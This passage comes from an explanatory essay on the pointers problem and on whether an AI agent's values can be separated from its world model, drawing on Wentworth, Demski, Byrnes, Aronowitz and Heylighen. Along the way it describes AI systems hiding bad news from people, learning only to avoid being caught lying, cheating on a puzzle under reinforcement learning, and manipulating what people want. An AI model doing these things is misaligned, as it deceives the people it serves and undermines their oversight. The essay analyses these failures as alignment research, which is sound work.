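where u is the person's utility and X stands for the variables in the person's own world model. Most of these variables are latent, meaning that the person infers them and never senses them directly. Trees and other people's happiness are latent variables in this sense.

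People want the things they care about to be real, not just to believe they are. Suppose an AI system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. If a massacre is taking place in one world but the pictures don't show it, the person will rank that world as high as a peaceful one. A system that optimised such rankings might learn to keep massacres out of the news. It should serve the real state of what the person cares about instead of the person's estimate of it. But the things people care about are defined only within their own models of the world, and some may match nothing outside those models. It is unclear, for example, what the system should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy.

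A system that used the person's world model would make the person's mistakes. It could use its own, better model, but that model might not contain the variables u depends on. Wentworth thinks that many concepts carry over. Studying one tree tells you about other trees, so even an alien would probably notice the pattern. But he lacks a general way to tell when a latent variable corresponds to something in the world, and to what.

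Abram Demski's 2021 follow-up, also titled *The Pointers Problem*, uses the example of depression. If five symptoms tend to occur together, a model that links every pair needs ten links, while a model with one hidden cause, "depression", needs five. People may adopt the second model because it is simpler, and then want to get rid of depression. An AI system that tracks all ten links has no variable for depression, so it could aim to convince people that depression is gone, which is not what they want. Demski suggests that the system should use whichever model people would trust to track depression better than they can, as they might trust a leading psychiatrist.

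Both posts concern two minds, but the problem also arises inside one network if its world model keeps learning after the value part is in place. It also arises if someone moves the value part to another network. Putting the same coin part into an agent that learned a different maze is a fair test only if both agents represent coins the same way, or if someone translates between their representations.

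### Value functions that read a world model

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects advanced AI to have a value function that depends on its concepts. In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), he describes an agent with a learned world model, a learned value function and a planner. The value function takes the world model's latent variables as its input, so it can score abstract ideas as well as sights and sounds. For example, you can like football only because your world model contains the concept of football. You might enjoy a pattern of sounds you have never come across, but you can't plan to hear it until you have a concept of it.

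The reward function takes whatever input its designer chose, such as whether someone is pressing a button. Many value functions over the agent's concepts will fit the same history of rewards. An agent that loses reward whenever someone catches it lying may come to dislike lying, or only to dislike getting caught.

Byrnes thinks such an agent can learn facts without changing its desires. In his example from *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda may change someone's travel plans but not what they want from a trip. He expects beliefs and desires to form two connected but separate learned structures, whereas he takes Wentworth to expect one structure that contains both.

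This picture comes from a theory of the brain and from a type of reinforcement learning that plans with a learned model, and applying it to future systems is an assumption. One commenter on the 2021 post thought that, in a neural network, value would more likely be another output of the network that models the world. Training on reward would then change both the concepts and how much the agent likes them. A developer might prevent this by masking the gradient where the value function takes input from the world model, so that only prediction errors change the concepts. Reward would still affect the concepts indirectly by influencing where the agent goes and what it sees.

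The value function Byrnes describes also contains more than values. If the agent wants to invent a better microscope and realises that it needs a smaller laser, the value function has to mark the smaller laser as valuable too. Choosing good subgoals is part of being competent, and Byrnes doubts that the brain's value function distinguishes means from ends. Replacing the whole function would remove the subgoals along with the goal, and the agent would have to work out new subgoals by planning. He accepts that even freezing desires might reduce capability somewhat, depending on how much the agent relies on habit instead of foresight.

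### When the concepts change

Suppose the grid agent's value part is a list of preference weights for features of its world model, as with successor features. With weights of 1 for apples and −1 for coins, the agent seeks apples and avoids coins. If further learning swapped the positions of the two features, the same weights would make it seek coins and avoid apples. An inspector comparing the value part before and after would find no difference. A developer can repair this fairly easily by running the old and new world models on the same mazes, seeing how the features moved, and rearranging the weights to match.

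New distinctions are harder to handle. Suppose every round red object in training was an apple, and the agent later learns to tell apples from red balls, so that one feature becomes two. The weight for apples should presumably stay at 1, but the weight for balls could be 0, 1 or something else. The old mazes don't determine it, because none of them contained a ball.

Researchers call such cases ontological crises. Byrnes gives the example of an AI system with the goal "Do what I want you to do". The goal is clear enough while the system models its user as a single rational agent, but becomes less clear once the system learns that the user's wishes conflict and vary with the context.

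By 2025 he had become more pessimistic about giving an AI system a desire by marking a concept such as "human flourishing" as good. Such a concept is a bundle of associations that usually go together, but a new technology might make possible an action that fits some of them and violates others. A person would keep consulting their own feelings, but an AI system with only a marked concept might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones that have no value attached, and become indifferent.

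Byrnes suspects that people underestimate this problem because to them "flourishing" partly means "good". When they ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they use all their moral reasoning to answer, so the concept always seems to extend sensibly. Language models also give reasonable answers about strange futures, but Byrnes argues that these cases are not really new to them because the internet is full of science fiction. One commenter is more hopeful, pointing out that Claude Opus already reasons in detail about somewhat unfamiliar cases, and that people get much of their morality from culture. Byrnes leans towards expecting blatant failures, but admits he has no crisp argument for this.

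People face such crises too. Demski imagines someone who justifies honesty and family duty by the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy, and who then learns there are no ghosts. They could keep the duties and drop the explanation, drop both, or keep only some of the duties. They might not trust their first reaction, and would want to think carefully about which option was right. Even with perfect knowledge of their old values, an AI system might not be able to determine which option to help them with.

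### Dividing up the possibilities

The part of an agent that represents values might simply refer to whatever concepts the agent's knowledge provides. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that in people, values also influence knowledge, because they can persist in how a person divides up a decision. Planning requires a state space, a coarse division of everything that could happen into a few cases worth comparing. A person can have a concept without using it in this division. For example, someone may know what spicy food is but never consider whether to eat it.

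Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes in keeping meat and dairy apart, but she still plans lunch by asking herself "meat or dairy?", which can lead to a different lunch than "spicy or not?" would. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, and that part of her still holds the old values.

The argument has two premises. People's state spaces carry information about values that is missing from their current rewards, and this information has intelligible causes, such as culture or a person's past. Aronowitz then has to rule out the possibility that a state space only reflects the agent's values and is no part of them. She accepts that this is true of some artificial agents. A designer who knows an agent's rewards and surroundings can choose its state space by calculating

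value of a representation = expected utility of the best plan made with it − cost of using it.

A robot that trims a hedge maze needs to know the heights of the hedges, while one that only walks through it needs only a floor plan. In both cases, the reward determines the state space. She argues that people don't recalculate their state spaces whenever their values change, because doing so would take a lot of effort and be risky.

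Much of the evidence comes from experiments on how people divide what they see into events. In one experiment, French speakers watching films were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when somebody changed direction, which matches how the two languages use verbs of motion. This supports the premise about culture, but noticing changes of direction is hardly a value. Aronowitz has found no experiment that tests whether past values persist in the way Masha's are supposed to.

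It is also debatable whether a leftover division should count as a value or as bad planning. Another of her characters, Hamza, always chooses the option that is best for birds. Suppose he is buying windows, which kill the following numbers of birds a year (the numbers are invented):

| | Visible coating | Transparent coating |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pane | 1 | 7 |
| Double-pane | 1 | 5 |

If Hamza compares single-pane with double-pane windows, the averages are 4 and 3 birds killed. He orders double-pane, and the shop may send him the kind that kills 5. If he compares the coatings instead, the averages are 1 and 6, and he gets a window that kills 1. He wants the same thing both times. Aronowitz would call him ambivalent if he consistently failed to draw the distinctions that matter to birds. One could also say he values birds fully but plans badly, and his purchases are consistent with both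 descriptions.

Either way, a developer who replaces the value part of a trained network can end up with an agent that, like Masha, has new values but still divides up the world in the old way. For example, an agent trained only on apples might sort squares into walls, apples and everything else, so a new value part with a weight for coins would have no feature to apply the weight to. Training on many goals would help, because the agent would need every distinction that mattered to any of them. But a network of limited size has to ignore something, and what it ignores will depend on its training goals.

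### Relevance and the frame problem

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) goes further and denies that intelligence and values can be absolutely separate. He therefore rejects the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any level of intelligence could in theory pursue any goal.

Heylighen argues that values filter the possibilities an agent considers. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess allows 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰⁰. A real agent has to ignore nearly all of them, a difficulty he calls the frame problem. Animals notice food and danger first because their perception and their values evolved together. Language models learned a similar filter from human text, in which a plausible continuation tends to be both true and acceptable to readers.

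These numbers rule out exhaustive search, which no practical system attempts, but not a filter that takes the goal as an input. For example, an agent can use the straight-line distance to a square to decide which routes to ignore, whichever square it wants to reach. Relevance depends on having some goal, but it doesn't follow that one particular goal has to be built into the knowledge. Chess programs play superbly with a single rigid goal, although Heylighen regards chess as a closed world, unlike most situations people face.

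Knowledge and values can still change separately after evolving together. Heylighen himself observes that people eat without restraint when they are hungry and remember their diets when they are less hungry. Their priorities change within hours while they still know where the food is.

His case about language models is weaker. He points out that a model will almost never complete "Killing innocent people is" with approval. But a good predictor must also be able to continue a villain's speech. Reinforcement learning can also make a model's rare behavior common, as when Qwen3-8B learned to cheat in Ward and colleagues' number puzzle.

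A more serious problem for separation is Heylighen's claim that living things have many mechanisms that respond to different situations and often conflict, rather than a separate "value" module or a single utility function. If an AI system's values were like that, the part representing them might have to be large.

### How small can a pointer be?

Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search would work best with a small pointer. The world model holds the detail of each concept, and the value part only has to specify which concept to aim for. Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and 33,732 labelled concepts, and specifying one of those concepts takes just over 15 bits. Specifying a thousand concepts, each with an 8-bit weight, would take about 23,000 bits, or 3 kilobytes. The total grows quickly if the criteria interact, as Heylighen thinks they do, because a thousand criteria form almost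 500,000 pairs. A pointer that included those pairs would still be tiny compared with the network, but an inspector could no longer read it at a glance.

Finding the right concept may be harder than storing the pointer. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth expects developers will usually have to build the target from the network's own concepts, and guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express than "human values". *The Pointer Resolution Problem* objects that the relevant concepts might exist but be very fuzzy.

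The pointer could also pick out a neighbouring concept. A discussion of Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* quotes the question of how anyone would know that some activity in a network means "human flourishing" and not "person saying the words 'human flourishing'". Developers could test this with cases where the two differ, such as a happy village where nobody uses the phrase and a miserable one where everybody does. But they would have to think of the right cases, and the agent may later meet cases they didn't test.

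The planner may also be hard to retarget. Shah pointed out that if a model considers only ten plans, most of the planning happens when it generates those ten. If all of them are routes to apples, changing the planner's target to coins will only select the route that passes closest to a coin. Wentworth replied that a general search breaks a problem into smaller ones and calls itself on each, so a developer should change only the outermost target and let the search set its own subgoals. As evidence that people can search this way, he listed a colleague's tasks, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Shah agreed that a network could have this structure but still expected trained systems to be more specialised.

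If retargeting works, the value part can be changed without changing the world model, but it still depends on the world model for its meaning. Similarly, anyone can turn a thermostat's dial without touching the boiler, but a setting of 68 is comfortable if the sensor measures in Fahrenheit and dangerous if it measures in Celsius. Separation then means that the value part reads the world model through a narrow, known interface, and that nothing else in the network favours a particular goal. Successor features have such an interface, where the preference weights are combined with the predicted features.

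This means Hubinger's inspector has to check more than the objective, because someone could change the agent's aim by altering the concept and leaving the pointer alone. A developer could freeze the features that the pointer reads while the rest of the network learns, but then the agent's understanding of what it cares about would never improve. Rechecking the interface after each stage of learning would avoid that problem but require repeated inspections. Wentworth already expects developers to retarget regularly during training, while the search is still forming.

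Byrnes suggests that human compassion relies on a detector for other people, which the brain learns from direct encounters and updates only when someone is present, although the detector still responds to thoughts about absent people. This would explain why hurting people who will never find out doesn't usually teach us to stop caring about them. The theory is speculative, but it suggests that a developer could let a concept change only when there is good evidence to correct it.

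### Knowing what people value

A network that predicts human text well has to represent much about what people value. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* notes that current models learn concepts such as "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" very early, because their training starts with vast amounts of human writing. Knowing what these words mean is a capability. A nurse and a con artist may be equally good at predicting which news will upset a patient, but use the prediction for opposite purposes.

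Erasing everything in a model that represents human values would make it worse at understanding stories, giving advice and noticing harm. Separation should instead target the connection between this knowledge and the model's choices. Gilg and colleagues' experiment suggests that this connection can change while the knowledge stays. The same Gemma model disfavoured harmful tasks as a normal assistant and favoured them as an evil character, and it had to recognise harm in both roles.

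Heylighen instead distinguishes the "acquired preferences" of AI systems from the "inherent values" of living things, which have bodies to keep alive. But he also defines values as systematic preferences. By that definition, a model that reliably refuses to help build bombs has a value, wherever the refusal came from.

Researchers could test for the connection with two kinds of task. In one, the model would predict which of two outcomes a described person would prefer, and in the other it would choose between them itself. An edit that changed only the model's values should change its choices but not its predictions. Cho and colleagues' edit for value entanglement would probably fail this test, because reversing the morality direction also made Qwen's moral ratings match people's less closely.

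Training could keep a model's values apart from the concepts they are about only if the two sometimes differed. If a model always earns reward for doing what people approve of, a single feature can serve both as its knowledge of approval and as its reason to act. The data would also need cases where the agent pursues one goal while predicting that another agent will pursue a different one, such as going for the apple while predicting that the other agent will go for the coin.

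A developer might want to reconnect values and concepts by pointing the value part at the model's knowledge of what people want. Demski calls this a compressed pointer. The system's own goal would be simple, and it would learn about human goals as it would any other fact. Its aim would then improve as its knowledge did, but any mistake about what people want would also become a mistake in its aim. Demski also warns that, while such a system is still uncertain about what people want, it has an incentive to manipulate them into wanting things that are easier to provide.
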